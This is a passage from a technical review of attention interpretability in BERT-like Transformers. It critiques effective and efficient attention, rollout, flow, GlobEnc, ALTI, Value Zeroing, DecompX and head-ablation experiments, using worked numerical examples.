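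To test whether this matters, they trained a small Transformer encoder on IMDB film reviews. They sampled reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and used Brunner and colleagues' method to build 1,000 alternative attention maps for each. Every alternative required scores with a rank above 64, so the head could not have produced any of them.

Bhardwaj and colleagues' result weakens the claim that attention weights are arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the output determines them uniquely. They prove that alternatives within the rank limit exist for the scores before the softmax. To construct them, they choose changes from the null space for 64 independent rows of scores, then build the remaining rows from these in the same proportions as before. They have no such proof for the weights after the softmax, and suggest only that smaller keys make those weights more identifiable.

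The failed search is weak evidence that no alternatives exist after the softmax, because it changed each row at random and independently of the others, which almost always produces a score matrix of high rank. Counting the adjustable numbers suggests that alternatives do exist. If the keys change slightly, each token's query still has 64 adjustable numbers, and the token's output has only 64 numbers to restore, so a small adjustment to the query should usually bring back the old output. With 66 or more tokens, most such changes would leave the attention weights different from the original ones.

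Bhardwaj and colleagues also propose two designs that make attention more identifiable. One uses smaller keys, and the other enlarges the value vectors to 512 numbers and adds the heads' outputs together instead of joining them end to end. On IMDB, accuracy was 80.3% with the standard design, 88.4% with keys of a single number, and 87.7% with the larger value vectors. These were small models trained from scratch, so the gains may not carry over to BERT. The larger value vectors remained independent only up to about 380 tokens, short of their theoretical limit. The researchers attribute this to similarities between words, which make it easier to build one vector from others as a text gets longer.

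### Effective attention on five GLUE tasks

The main test of effective attention on GLUE is Sun and Marasović's *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021). They fine-tuned BERT-base on RTE, MRPC, QNLI, SST-2 and STS-B in the usual way, then computed standard and effective attention on test inputs and compared the two using three measures from Kovaleva and colleagues.

First, they used Kovaleva and colleagues' image-recognition network to sort 1,000 randomly chosen maps per task by shape. In this table, the first column combines maps that have only vertical stripes with those that also have a diagonal, and each cell gives the percentage for ordinary attention followed by that for effective attention:

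| Task | Vertical stripes | Block | Diagonal only | Heterogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 43.1 → 14.3 | 4.5 → 32.6 | 7.4 → 12.8 | 45.1 → 40.3 |
| MRPC | 46.7 → 16.6 | 3.4 → 25.5 | 10.2 → 17.4 | 39.8 → 40.4 |
| QNLI | 43.1 → 8.5 | 4.7 → 29.3 | 7.4 → 15.8 | 45.1 → 46.4 |
| SST-2 | 17.6 → 15.4 | 38.5 → 33.8 | 6.1 → 11.5 | 37.8 → 39.4 |
| STS-B | 37.3 → 14.2 | 4.0 → 36.0 | 8.2 → 10.3 | 50.4 → 39.4 |

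With effective attention, vertical stripes became much rarer and blocks much more common on every task except SST-2. Because stripes usually fall on special tokens, Sun and Marasović conclude that effective attention leaves out those tokens and is better for finding linguistic features of the end task. However, the share of heterogeneous maps, which Kovaleva and colleagues took as the upper bound on heads that might capture linguistic structure, hardly changed on three tasks and fell on the other two. The increase was mostly in blocks, which show only that tokens attend to others in the same text.

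Second, they examined the last layer's [CLS] row. With ordinary attention, [SEP] was one of the two most heavily weighted token types on every task except QNLI. With effective attention, it was in the top two only on SST-2. Punctuation also lost weight, and the weight appeared to shift to nouns, pronouns and verbs. In one RTE example, a head's ordinary map emphasised [SEP], while its effective map highlighted each mention of "antibiotics".

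[CLS] kept its weight in effective attention, in its own row and in the rows of other tokens. This contradicts Brunner and colleagues' layer 4 example and differs from the results of norm-based analysis, in which both special tokens contributed little. Sun and Marasović see the result as a sign of task learning because they associate [SEP] with pre-training and [CLS] only with fine-tuning. But BERT's next-sentence prediction also uses [CLS], so its large effective weight could equally come from pre-training.

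Third, Sun and Marasović compared the maps before and after fine-tuning. The last two layers changed the most with both kinds of attention. They treat this agreement as further evidence that effective attention captures features of the end task. The agreement shows that Kovaleva and colleagues' finding does not depend on weight in the null space, but it is not a reason to prefer one kind of map over the other.

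### Length, padding and numerical rank

On STS-B, the share of block maps rose from 4% to 36%. An increase this large is surprising because few STS-B pairs are likely to exceed 64 tokens, and the pair about the bird in the sink has only about 20. If the value vectors are independent, the two maps should be identical for most inputs.

Padding could explain this. Programs often fill short inputs with dummy tokens so that all inputs have the same length, and BERT gives these tokens an attention weight of zero. Sun and Marasović set a maximum length of 128 tokens, and define the size of the value matrix by that maximum rather than by the number of tokens in the input. They do not mention padding, but if they padded every input to 128 tokens and kept the dummy tokens in the value matrix, even a ten-token sentence would have a null space of at least 64 dimensions.

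The effective map would then depend on tokens that the model masks out. If the third token in the first example were padding, the weights would be (0.5, 0.5, 0), but effective attention would still give the padding a weight of 1/3. Some of the weight that effective attention appeared to remove from [SEP] might therefore have gone to padding.

The calculated rank also depends on the program's cut-off for zero. The program measures how far the value vectors extend in each independent direction, using quantities called singular values, and counts those that aren't zero. Rounding errors usually turn a value that should be zero into a tiny number, so the program treats anything below the cut-off as zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues used a cut-off of about 0.00006 times the largest singular value. Sun and Marasović refer only to singular values that "equal zero" and give no cut-off. A high cut-off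 would create a null space even for short inputs, though removing that null space would change the head's output slightly.

The classification of shapes raises further doubts. Kovaleva and colleagues trained the network on ordinary maps, and Sun and Marasović don't report testing it on effective ones, which can contain negative values. The network also labelled 38.5% of the ordinary SST-2 maps as blocks, although each SST-2 input has no second text to separate from the first. The figures for ordinary maps are identical for RTE and QNLI in four of the five original shapes. One row may be a copying error, probably QNLI's, because its percentages sum to 100.3.

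For these reasons, the study is not good evidence that effective attention corrects heatmaps of typical GLUE inputs. The finding that [SEP] loses weight is better supported for the long passages that Brunner and colleagues studied. Repeating the comparison without padding, with a stated cut-off and separate results for inputs above and below 64 tokens, would show how much of this finding holds on GLUE.

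### Efficient attention

In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) defend attention as a source of explanations but agree that non-unique weights are a problem. They argue that a faithful explanation must support claims such as "if the attention weights had been different, the prediction would have been different". Such a claim fails if other weights give the same prediction. They also object that effective attention is hard to interpret because its weights can be negative, and a negative weight cannot be a share in a mixture.

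Their alternative, efficient attention, removes only the changes in the null space that sum to zero, so each row still sums to 1. In the first example, every change in the null space sums to zero, so efficient attention is also (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

Efficient attention can be negative, although Naim and Asher claim to prove that it never is. Suppose the value vectors are the single numbers 0, 1 and 2, and the weights are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The changes to the weights that preserve both their sum and the output are the multiples of (1, −2, 1). Removing the weights' component along this vector leaves 0.758, 0.333 and −0.092, which still sum to 1 and give the same output, 0.15.

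Efficient attention can also preserve a stripe that effective attention removes. If two words have the value vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), [SEP] has (0, 0), and the weights are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, effective attention reduces the weight on [SEP] to zero. Efficient attention leaves it at 0.9, because no other weights sum to 1 and give the same output.

Naim and Asher ran three experiments on text classification, using simpler networks with a single attention layer rather than BERT. In the first, they replaced ordinary attention with efficient attention, which should not change the predictions. The predictions changed by a root-mean-square difference of 0.02 to 0.03. They attribute this difference to approximation errors, but it is large for rounding alone.

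In their second experiment, Naim and Asher took alternative weights, trained with another team's method to give similar predictions, and reported that the efficient versions of the original and alternative weights differed negligibly. But on one measure in their appendix, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1, the average distance between the efficient versions was 0.15 on AG News, 0.29 on film-review sentences, 0.33 on IMDB and 0.70 on 20 Newsgroups. They consider this measure less robust than their others. However, their mathematics guarantees the same efficient attention only if the attention layer's output is the same, and two different outputs can lead to similar predictions.

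In the third experiment, replacing each weight α with 1 − α changed the predictions. For a 200-word review, the new weights sum to 199 instead of 1 unless they are rescaled, and the paper does not mention rescaling. The experiment therefore shows that an extreme change to attention affects predictions, which few critics would dispute.

Two of Naim and Asher's more general arguments hold up better. They argue that if attention had no effect on predictions, a Transformer would perform no better than its feed-forward networks alone. This is a good reason to think that attention matters to the model as a whole, but not that any particular heatmap explains a prediction. They also note that a film review may contain several passages that each justify the label, so two sets of weights that highlight different passages could both point to real reasons for the prediction. They accept that a complete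 explanation would also have to cover the residual connections, layer normalisation and feed-forward networks.

### Unique weights and faithful explanations

A heatmap of a short sentence can be unfaithful even when its attention weights are unique. For "that , in itself , is extraordinary .", every head's weights are identifiable if the value vectors are linearly independent. But the last layer's weights in the row for "itself" are irrelevant to the label, because the classifier uses only the [CLS] vector.

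Identifiability also concerns the head's output, which is far more detailed than the model's prediction. An MNLI model reduces its final [CLS] vector to three probabilities, so many different head outputs can lead to the same answer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, therefore bases its criticism of attention on findings that different attention distributions can produce the same or nearly the same predictions. This can happen at any input length, even after the null space is removed.

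A trained model computes exactly one set of weights for each input, and a heatmap shows those weights correctly even when others would give the same output. If such alternatives exist, the output did not require the weights shown. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), observing a pattern therefore does not prove that it was necessary.

A model also generally can't switch to the alternative weights without changing its outputs on other inputs. In *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, Konda (2026) studied simplified networks of single-head attention layers, with no residual connections or feed-forward networks. In these networks, the outputs for all possible inputs usually determine the matrices that produce the attention scores, so a different scoring rule may match the original on one input but will normally differ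 on others. The difference can be very hard to detect in practice. An observer who knows only the derivatives of the output at the zero input would see no effect from the last layer's scores below order 3 in a one-layer network, or below order 55 in a four-layer one.

Effective attention can hide a dependence that the ordinary weights show. Heads with weights (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5, 0) have the same effective attention. If a word with the value vector (0, 1) replaces the third word and the weights stay the same, the first head's output changes from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.2, 0.8), while the second head's output doesn't change. The third word's ordinary weights, 0.6 and 0, reflect this difference, but its effective weight is 1/3 in both heads.

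## Tracing words through all the layers

In a heatmap of layer 11, the column label "not" identifies only the input token at that position. The ten earlier layers have already mixed information from other tokens into the vector there. In "it is not a great movie", that vector may contain a good deal of information from "great", so a large weight in the column could pass on information from either word or both.

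### How much of the word is left

Brunner and colleagues first tested whether a vector can still be matched to its input word. They used the MRPC development set and pre-trained BERT-base rather than a model fine-tuned on MRPC. For each layer, they trained a linear map to turn the layer's vectors back into input vectors, then checked whether the closest input vector in the same example, measured by angle, belonged to the right token. It did for 93% of the tokens in the last layer. Without the trained map, vectors stayed close to their input words up to layer 4, and the match then became steadily worse.

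A vector can be recognisable as "not" and still depend mostly on other words. To measure this dependence, Brunner and colleagues computed how strongly each later vector responds to a small change in each input vector. If *e*<sub>j</sub> is the vector at position *j* in some layer and *x*<sub>i</sub> is the input vector of token *i*, the contribution of token *i* is

$$c_{ij}=\frac{\lVert \partial e_j/\partial x_i\rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j/\partial x_k\rVert}$$

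| After layer | Median contribution of the position's own word | Positions where another token contributes more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

The final 10.7% is still about six times an even share for a 58-token input. Most of the rest comes from nearby words, although the contribution from tokens more than ten positions away grows in the deeper layers. These percentages measure sensitivity, so they are not literally shares of a vector's content. They may also differ in the last layers of a fine-tuned model, where attention usually changes most.

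The results support a limited use of word labels. The vector in the "not" column usually depends more on "not" than on any other single word, but in the last layers about three positions in ten depend more on another word than on their own. Averaging all 144 maps of a model is harder to justify, because it combines the weights on a position as if its vector held the same information in every layer.

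### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of tracing later vectors back to the input words. Attention rollout treats each attention weight as the proportion of content that one vector takes from another. It has four steps:

1. Average the attention maps of all heads in each layer.
2. Halve every weight, then add 0.5 to each token's weight on itself to represent the residual connection.
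3. Multiply the resulting maps together, from the first layer to the last.
4. Read the row for the vector of interest, which is [CLS] in a classifier.

If *Ā*<sub>l</sub> is the averaged map of layer *l* and *I* is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the rollout *R*<sub>l</sub> is

$$\hat A_l=0.5\,\bar A_l+0.5\,I,\qquad R_1=\hat A_1,\qquad R_l=\hat A_l R_{l-1}$$

The multiplication finds the product of the weights along every route from an input token to the later vector, then adds up these products.

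Take a model with two tokens and two layers. In the first layer, the attention rows are (0.5, 0.5) for token 1 and (0.1, 0.9) for token 2. In the second, they are (0.2, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5). With the residual connection, the first-layer rows become (0.75, 0.25) and (0.05, 0.95), and token 1's second-layer row becomes (0.6, 0.4). Its rollout is therefore

$$0.6\,(0.75,\,0.25)+0.4\,(0.05,\,0.95)=(0.47,\,0.53)$$

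The raw last-layer row, (0.2, 0.8), suggests that token 2 matters four times as much as token 1, but the rollout gives them almost equal weight. Most of this difference comes from the residual connection, since multiplying the raw maps without it gives (0.18, 0.82), which is close to the raw last-layer row.

Rollout estimates how content would spread if this depended only on attention weights and a fixed residual share. It ignores value vectors, normalisation and feed-forward networks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which applies the method to Transformers that predict a number, therefore uses "information flow" to mean only the propagation that rollout encodes, not the exact changes in the model's vectors.

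### Attention flow

Attention flow uses the same adjusted maps but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. For each input token, it computes the most that could flow between the later vector and that token without exceeding any pipe's capacity. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and routes that share a pipe must split its capacity.

In the two-token example, pipes of capacity 0.6 and 0.4 connect token 1's second-layer vector to the two first-layer vectors. The maximum flow to input token 1 is min(0.6, 0.75) + min(0.4, 0.05) = 0.65. For input token 2 it is also min(0.6, 0.25) + min(0.4, 0.95) = 0.65. The scores sum to 1.3 because the algorithm computes the flow to each input token separately. Abnar and Zuidema found that flow tends to spread its scores over a set of important tokens, while rollout concentrates them on fewer.

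Flow also takes much more computing time than rollout. Its time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, while rollout's grows with the square, so doubling the length of an input multiplies the time by 16 for flow and by 4 for rollout.

Abnar and Zuidema first tested the methods on a small six-layer Transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They compared the final layer's scores with input gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word. The average rank correlation was 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. When they instead compared the scores with how much the prediction changed after replacing each word with an unknown-word token, the correlations were 0.29, 0.71 and 0.70.

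Their only GLUE test, on 100 SST-2 sentences with a fine-tuned DistilBERT (a smaller, six-layer version of BERT), was much less encouraging. The correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 across sentences. Multiplying maps therefore hardly helped on film-review sentiment, although it helped a good deal on a task where one noun usually determines the answer.

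### The share that comes from other tokens

Rollout assumes an equal split between attention and the residual connection. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) measured the actual split in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*. They extended their norm-based analysis, which uses the length of the vector each token contributes instead of the token's attention weight.

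The residual connection is easy to include, because it simply adds the token's own previous vector. Layer normalisation looks harder, since it rescales the whole sum at once. But if *y* is the sum of the pieces *y*<sub>j</sub>, one from each token, then

$$\mathrm{LN}(y)=\sum_j \frac{y_j-m(y_j)}{s(y)}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

Here *m*(*y*<sub>j</sub>) is the average of the entries in the piece *y*<sub>j</sub>, *s*(*y*) is the standard deviation of the entries in the whole sum *y*, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The normalised vector is again exactly a sum of one piece per token, plus the constant β.

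For each position, the researchers then compared the length of everything that came from other tokens with the length of what came from the token itself. The mixing ratio is the first length divided by the sum of the two. They computed it for pre-trained BERT-base on Wikipedia passages:

| What the calculation includes | Average share from other tokens |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% |
| Lengths of contributions | 85.2% |
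| Attention weights and an equal residual share, as in rollout | 48.6% |
| Lengths and the actual residual connection | 22.3% |
| Lengths, residual connection and normalisation | 18.8% |

They found similar trends on sentences from SST-2 and MNLI, although they did not fine-tune the models. The heads' output is short compared with the residual vector because the value and output matrices tend to shrink vectors, and because large attention weights often fall on tokens whose transformed value vectors are short. The learned scaling in the normalisation step reduces the heads' share further.

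Rollout depends heavily on the residual share. With the same attention weights, raising the residual share in the two-token example from 0.5 to 0.8 changes token 1's rollout from (0.47, 0.53) to (0.76, 0.24), which reverses the ranking of the two tokens.

In BERT-base, the mixing ratio is also higher for common words than for rare ones (the rank correlation between frequency rank and mixing ratio is −0.54), which means that vectors at common words contain more from the surrounding context. The vector at "not" therefore probably loses its original content faster than the vector at a rarer word like "forthright". This pattern does not hold in smaller versions of BERT.

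A little mixing in each layer can add up to heavy mixing overall, so a mixing ratio of 18.8% per layer is compatible with Brunner and colleagues' finding that a word contributes only about a tenth (10.7%) of its final vector. If every layer kept 81.2% of a vector, about 8% of the original would be left after twelve layers (0.812<sup>12</sup> = 0.08), not counting content that leaves a position and later returns. If every layer kept 51.4%, rollout's average, only 0.03% would be left. The two studies measure different things, so the near match between 8% and 10.7% could be a coincidence.

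*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi et al., 2023) objects to the ratio for a related reason. The residual connection carries a vector that earlier layers have already mixed with information from other tokens, so counting all of it as the token's own content understates the role of context.

### Including the rest of the layer

Kobayashi and colleagues' analysis stops after a layer's first normalisation, before the feed-forward network, second residual connection and second normalisation. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) adds the second residual connection and normalisation. It leaves out the feed-forward network's direct effect because the network's output does not split into one piece per token. It then multiplies the resulting maps across layers, as rollout does, but without adding 0.5 for the residual connection, since the maps already include the real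 one.

They tested each addition on BERT-base models fine-tuned on SST-2 and MNLI. The table gives the average rank correlation between the final [CLS] scores and gradient × input, a method that multiplies each input vector by the gradient of the correct label's score:

| Maps combined by rollout | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| Weights with an equal residual share (attention rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 |
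| Weights with a measured residual share | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Lengths of contributions only | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Lengths with an equal residual share | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Lengths with the actual residual connection | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| The same plus the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 |
| The same plus both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Lengths and an accurate residual share account for most of the improvement. Combining the layers also helps, since the last layer's GlobEnc map alone has a correlation of only 0.41 on SST-2.

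On SST-2, adding only the first normalisation makes the scores worse than those from raw attention, even though the decomposition is exact up to that point. Modarressi and colleagues found that the two normalisation steps in a layer have unusually large learned weights that work in opposite directions, and they suspect that the effects partly cancel. An analysis that includes more of the steps in half a layer can therefore be a worse guide to the whole layer. The 18.8% figure also describes the vector midway through a layer, not the one that the next layer receives.

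The high correlations show that GlobEnc agrees with gradient × input, but this doesn't establish faithfulness, because gradient × input is only one attribution method. Modarressi and colleagues also used the length of the gradient product and discarded its sign, so a word that counts strongly against the label scores as high as one that counts strongly for it. This may be why GlobEnc, which never uses the label, can agree so well with a method that does.

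Speed is a practical reason to use such approximations. Tracing every vector in every layer with gradients took about two hours for 256 SST-2 sentences, while all the methods in the table together took five seconds.

### Contributions that cancel

Like the original norm-based analysis, GlobEnc measures each token's contribution by its vector length, which ignores cancellation between contributions. Suppose three tokens contribute (5, 0), (−4, 0) and (1, 1) to an output of (2, 1). The first two account for 86% of the total length, although they mostly cancel each other.

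Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, instead measure how close each contribution is to the output. Their method, ALTI, uses the same decomposition as Kobayashi and colleagues up to the first normalisation. If *y*<sub>i</sub> is the output for token *i* at that point and *T*<sub>i</sub>(*x*<sub>j</sub>) is the piece that comes from token *j*, then

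$$c_{ij}=\frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-T_i(x_j)\rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k\max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-T_i(x_k)\rVert_1\big)}$$

‖·‖<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's numbers. The researchers prefer it to ordinary length because a few numbers in BERT's vectors are extremely large, and squaring them would make them dominate the result. ALTI then multiplies the contribution maps across layers.

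In the example, the output has a size of 3. The three contributions are at distances 4, 7 and 1 from it, so the numerators are 0, 0 and 2, and ALTI assigns the entire score to the third token. This deals with the cancellation but may overcorrect. The first token scores zero, even though removing only its contribution would change the output from (2, 1) to (−3, 1).

Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI on models fine-tuned on SST-2. In one test, they removed varying amounts of the highest-scoring tokens and averaged the resulting drops in the predicted label's probability, so a large drop is good. In another, they kept only the highest-scoring tokens, so a small drop is good.

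| Method | BERT, top tokens removed | BERT, only top tokens kept | RoBERTa, top tokens removed | DistilBERT, top tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.074 | 0.270 | 0.076 | 0.152 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.125 | 0.161 | 0.240 |
| Gradient | 0.204 | 0.076 | 0.190 | 0.230 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.084 | 0.223 | 0.295 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.269 | 0.332 |

Integrated gradients averages the gradient over steps between a blank input and the real one. ALTI did best in every column, and rollout did worst. GlobEnc, which agrees closely with gradients, scored below them on BERT. The comparison includes no random ranking, so it does not show how much better rollout is than chance.

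The switch from length to distance explains most of ALTI's lead. With the same decomposition, removing BERT's top tokens gave a score of 0.134 with lengths, 0.300 with ordinary distance, and 0.317 with the sum of absolute values. Adding the second normalisation, which had been crucial for GlobEnc, made almost no difference to ALTI. The large drop in the GlobEnc table may therefore come more from using lengths than from what the normalisation does to the information.

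Ferrando and colleagues also fine-tuned ten BERT models from different random parameters, and ALTI gave more consistent results across them than gradient methods did. Consistency is useful, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness. A method that always chose the rarest words would be perfectly consistent, whichever words the models used. The ten models might also really use different words, in which case a faithful method would give different results for each.

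### Removing a token's value vector

None of these methods includes the feed-forward network's direct effect. Mohebbi and colleagues avoid having to decompose it by changing the layer's computation and looking at the result. To find out how much token *j* contributes to token *i*, their method, Value Zeroing, sets *j*'s value vector to zero in every head of one layer, computes the layer's output again, and compares the new vector at position *i* with the original:

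$$C_{ij}=1-\cos\big(\tilde x_i^{\,\neg j},\ \tilde x_i\big)$$

Here *x̃*<sub>i</sub> is the original output and *x̃*<sub>i</sub><sup>¬j</sup> is the output without *j*'s value. The score is 0 if the vector's direction does not change. Because the comparison comes at the end of the layer, it covers both normalisation steps and the feed-forward network. Queries and keys stay as they were, so the attention weights do not change.

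Removing one value at a time can miss information that words share. If "dull" and "boring" supply nearly the same content, removing either may have little effect because the other remains. Mohebbi and colleagues also still have to combine the layers by rollout to trace words through the whole model.

Their tests cover grammatical agreement, not GLUE. They ran BERT-base, both pre-trained and fine-tuned on the task, on sentences such as "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", where "pictures" determines the choice between "do" and "does". Raw attention weights were worse than random scores at picking out the deciding word, while Value Zeroing gave it more weight across all layers than the other measures of mixing did.

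They then combined each method's scores across the layers and compared the results with the effect of blanking out each input token. For the fine-tuned model, the rank correlation was −0.07 for raw attention, −0.09 for GlobEnc, 0.19 for ALTI and 0.31 for Value Zeroing, the highest of all the methods.

When one word decides the answer, even a method that always finds it can score low on this measure, because blanking out the other tokens has almost no effect and their ranking is mostly noise. In a ten-token sentence, a method that always ranked the deciding word first and the other nine at random would have an average correlation of only 0.27. A correlation of 0.31 is therefore compatible with Value Zeroing usually finding the right word. The result is weaker evidence about SST-2 or MNLI, where several words may matter.

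### Keeping the contributions separate up to the classifier

Rollout loses information between layers even when the map of each layer is accurate. Suppose a vector is the sum of (1, 0) from "not" and (0, 1) from "great", so each word accounts for half. If the next layer uses only the first number, everything it passes on comes from "not". Rollout would still give each word half, because it records only each word's share of the vector and discards which number came from which word.

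Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid this by keeping the vectors. They write every vector as a sum of pieces, one for each input token:

$$x_i^{l}=\sum_{k=1}^{n}x_{i\leftarrow k}^{l}$$

Each piece then goes through the next layer separately. The attention heads combine the pieces belonging to the same input word, using the attention weights from the original run. The residual connections add the results to the earlier pieces, and normalisation is split as before.

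The feed-forward network contains a nonlinear activation function *f*, so applying *f* to each piece of an input and adding the results generally doesn't give the same output as applying *f* to the whole input. For each input *z*, DecompX replaces *f* with a straight line through the origin and the point (*z*, *f*(*z*)). It multiplies every piece of *z* by the line's slope, *f*(*z*)/*z*, so the pieces add up exactly to the original output.

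Word scores that add up exactly to the output can still divide it wrongly between the words. For example, BERT's activation function turns an input of −1 into about −0.16. If that input is the sum of 2 from "great" and −3 from "not", multiplying each by the slope of 0.16 gives "great" a score of 0.32 and "not" a score of −0.48. Without "not", however, the input would be 2 and the output about 1.95. By that measure, "not" changes the output by −2.11, more than four times its score.

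A smaller problem is that the learned constants in each layer belong to no input word. DecompX divides each constant among the words, giving more to those whose pieces are long and lie along the same line as the constant. Modarressi and colleagues chose this rule after preliminary tests and acknowledge that other rules are possible, so part of each word's score depends on which rule is used.

Finally, DecompX sends the pieces of the [CLS] vector through the classifier. This gives every input word a positive or negative amount for each label, and the amounts for a label add up to the model's pre-softmax score for it. For "by no means a great movie", DecompX could show "great" counting towards "positive" and "no" counting against it. In principle, the same procedure would divide an STS-B score of 3.8 into an amount for each token. Modarressi and colleagues report that DecompX consistently outperformed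 gradient-based methods and earlier vector-based ones in standard tests of faithfulness.

### Describing the mixture or explaining the label

Of these methods, only DecompX gives scores that depend on the label. The others measure what went into the [CLS] vector, so their scores would stay the same if someone replaced the classifier with one trained on a different question. For an MNLI example, they rank the words the same way for entailment, contradiction and neutral. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which applies rollout to a vision Transformer, describes the method as "not explicitly class-discriminative". Ferrando and colleagues list the same limitation for ALTI.

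| Method | What it estimates | Main approximation | Separate scores for each label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | mixing across all layers | attention weights stand for content, and the residual share is always half | no |
| Attention flow | the most that could pass between a word and a later vector | attention weights stand for capacities | no |
| Kobayashi and colleagues' mixing ratio | the share from other tokens in half a layer | length stands for influence | no |
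| GlobEnc | mixing across all layers | omits the feed-forward network's direct effect, and reduces vectors to lengths | no |
| ALTI | mixing across all layers | omits the feed-forward network, and gives distant contributions no credit | no |
| Value Zeroing | the effect of one token's value on a layer's output | removes one token at a time, and uses rollout between layers | no |
| DecompX | each word's part in a label's score | replaces curves with straight lines, and divides constants by a rule | yes |

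ALTI's results on SST-2 suggest that ranking words by their contribution to [CLS] can still identify the words behind a prediction. On a task with two labels and short sentences, the words that most affect the vector are often those that determine the label. But the ranking cannot show which label a word favours, and it may give a high score to content that the classifier ignores.

All seven methods also treat the attention weights as fixed. But a word can affect the prediction by changing those weights, because its vector also supplies a query and a key. If "no" causes a head to move its weight from "great" to "means", these methods attribute the head's output to the tokens whose values it collects, and they don't count the shift as an effect of "no". Mohebbi and colleagues fix the weights because removing the word from a layer's input would change the attention pattern, and the result would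 no longer describe the mixing in the original run. That is a good reason when measuring mixing, but an explanation of why the model predicted "negative" also has to include the word's effect on the attention pattern.

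## Experiments that disable heads or change attention weights

Researchers can test whether a head's attention pattern matters by replacing it and rerunning the model. Kovaleva and colleagues did this with their fine-tuned BERT-base models. To disable a head, they gave every token in an input of *L* tokens an attention weight of 1/*L*, so the head computed a plain average of the value vectors. They disabled one head at a time, then all 12 heads of a layer at once.

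On all seven tasks, disabling certain heads raised the score. The best gain from disabling a single head ranged from 0.1 points on STS-B to 1.2 points on MRPC. On MRPC and RTE, disabling a randomly chosen head raised the score on average. Disabling the whole first layer raised accuracy on RTE by 3.2 points, while the same kind of change lowered it by up to 0.2 points on QNLI and MNLI.

Kovaleva and colleagues conclude that BERT-base has many more parameters than these tasks need, and that some heads harm its performance. The evidence that some heads are harmful is much weaker than the evidence that some are unnecessary.

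### Does disabling heads improve BERT?

MRPC's validation set has 408 pairs of sentences, so a gain of 1.2 points is about five pairs. Kovaleva and colleagues used the same validation examples to pick the best of 144 heads and to measure its gain. Suppose that disabling a useless head changes the model's answer on seven pairs, with each change equally likely to be a correction or a new mistake. A net gain of at least five pairs requires six or seven corrections, which has a probability of 1/16. If all 144 heads were useless, disabling any one of about nine of them would still appear to improve the model by 1.2 points or more by chance.

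Removing a random head improved results on average on MRPC and RTE, and picking the best head can't explain that. But the improvement may be specific to one fine-tuned model, because all 144 comparisons use the same one as their baseline. If that model happened to get several borderline pairs wrong, many different small disturbances could correct them, and a second fine-tuned copy might not improve in the same way.

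The gain on RTE is the largest in the study and comes from one of its smallest datasets. RTE's validation set has 277 pairs, so a gain of 3.2 points means about nine more pairs classified correctly. Results on RTE also vary a good deal between training runs. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 3 points when Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) fine-tuned BERT-base with five random seeds per task, in the research paper behind the article in The Gradient. Kovaleva and colleagues report no repeated runs or significance tests. A better test would be to choose the heads on one part of the data, measure the gain on another, and repeat this for several fine-tuned copies of the model.

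Replacing a head's attention weights with uniform ones doesn't disable the head. For example, a head may do almost nothing because it gives 0.91 of its weight to a [SEP] token whose value vector is close to zero, and 0.01 to each of nine other tokens. Uniform weights raise each of those nine weights to 0.1, which makes the head's output vector about ten times as long. If accuracy then drops, the cause may be this unfamiliar output rather than the loss of a useful attention pattern.

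### How redundancy hides a head's role

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads more completely, by setting their output to zero. In a BERT-base model fine-tuned on MNLI, removing a single head usually changed accuracy little. They then removed all but one head in a layer, for each layer in turn. When they kept the best head, accuracy fell by at most 0.96 points, and none of the changes was significant at the 1% level. The result was nearly the same when they chose the head on 5,000 training examples and measured accuracy on the validation data, so it does not depend on using the test examples to choose heads.

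Michel and colleagues call such a head "redundant given the rest of the model". A head can do useful work and still be redundant in this sense. Suppose two heads both carry information about "not" to the [CLS] vector, and each adds 3 to the score for "negative" over "positive". The total of 6 gives "negative" a probability of 0.998. Disabling one head lowers the score to 3 and the probability to 0.95, so the answer stays the same. Disabling both lowers the score to 0 and the probability to 0.5. A researcher who disabled one head at a time would conclude that neither matters, although together they determine the answer.

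Experiments that remove many heads at once suggest that BERT has this kind of backup. Michel and colleagues could remove about 40% of all heads on MNLI, 50% on CoLA and MRPC, and 60% on SST-2 without a noticeable loss in performance. On MNLI, accuracy fell sharply when they removed more, even though the model could do without nearly any single head.

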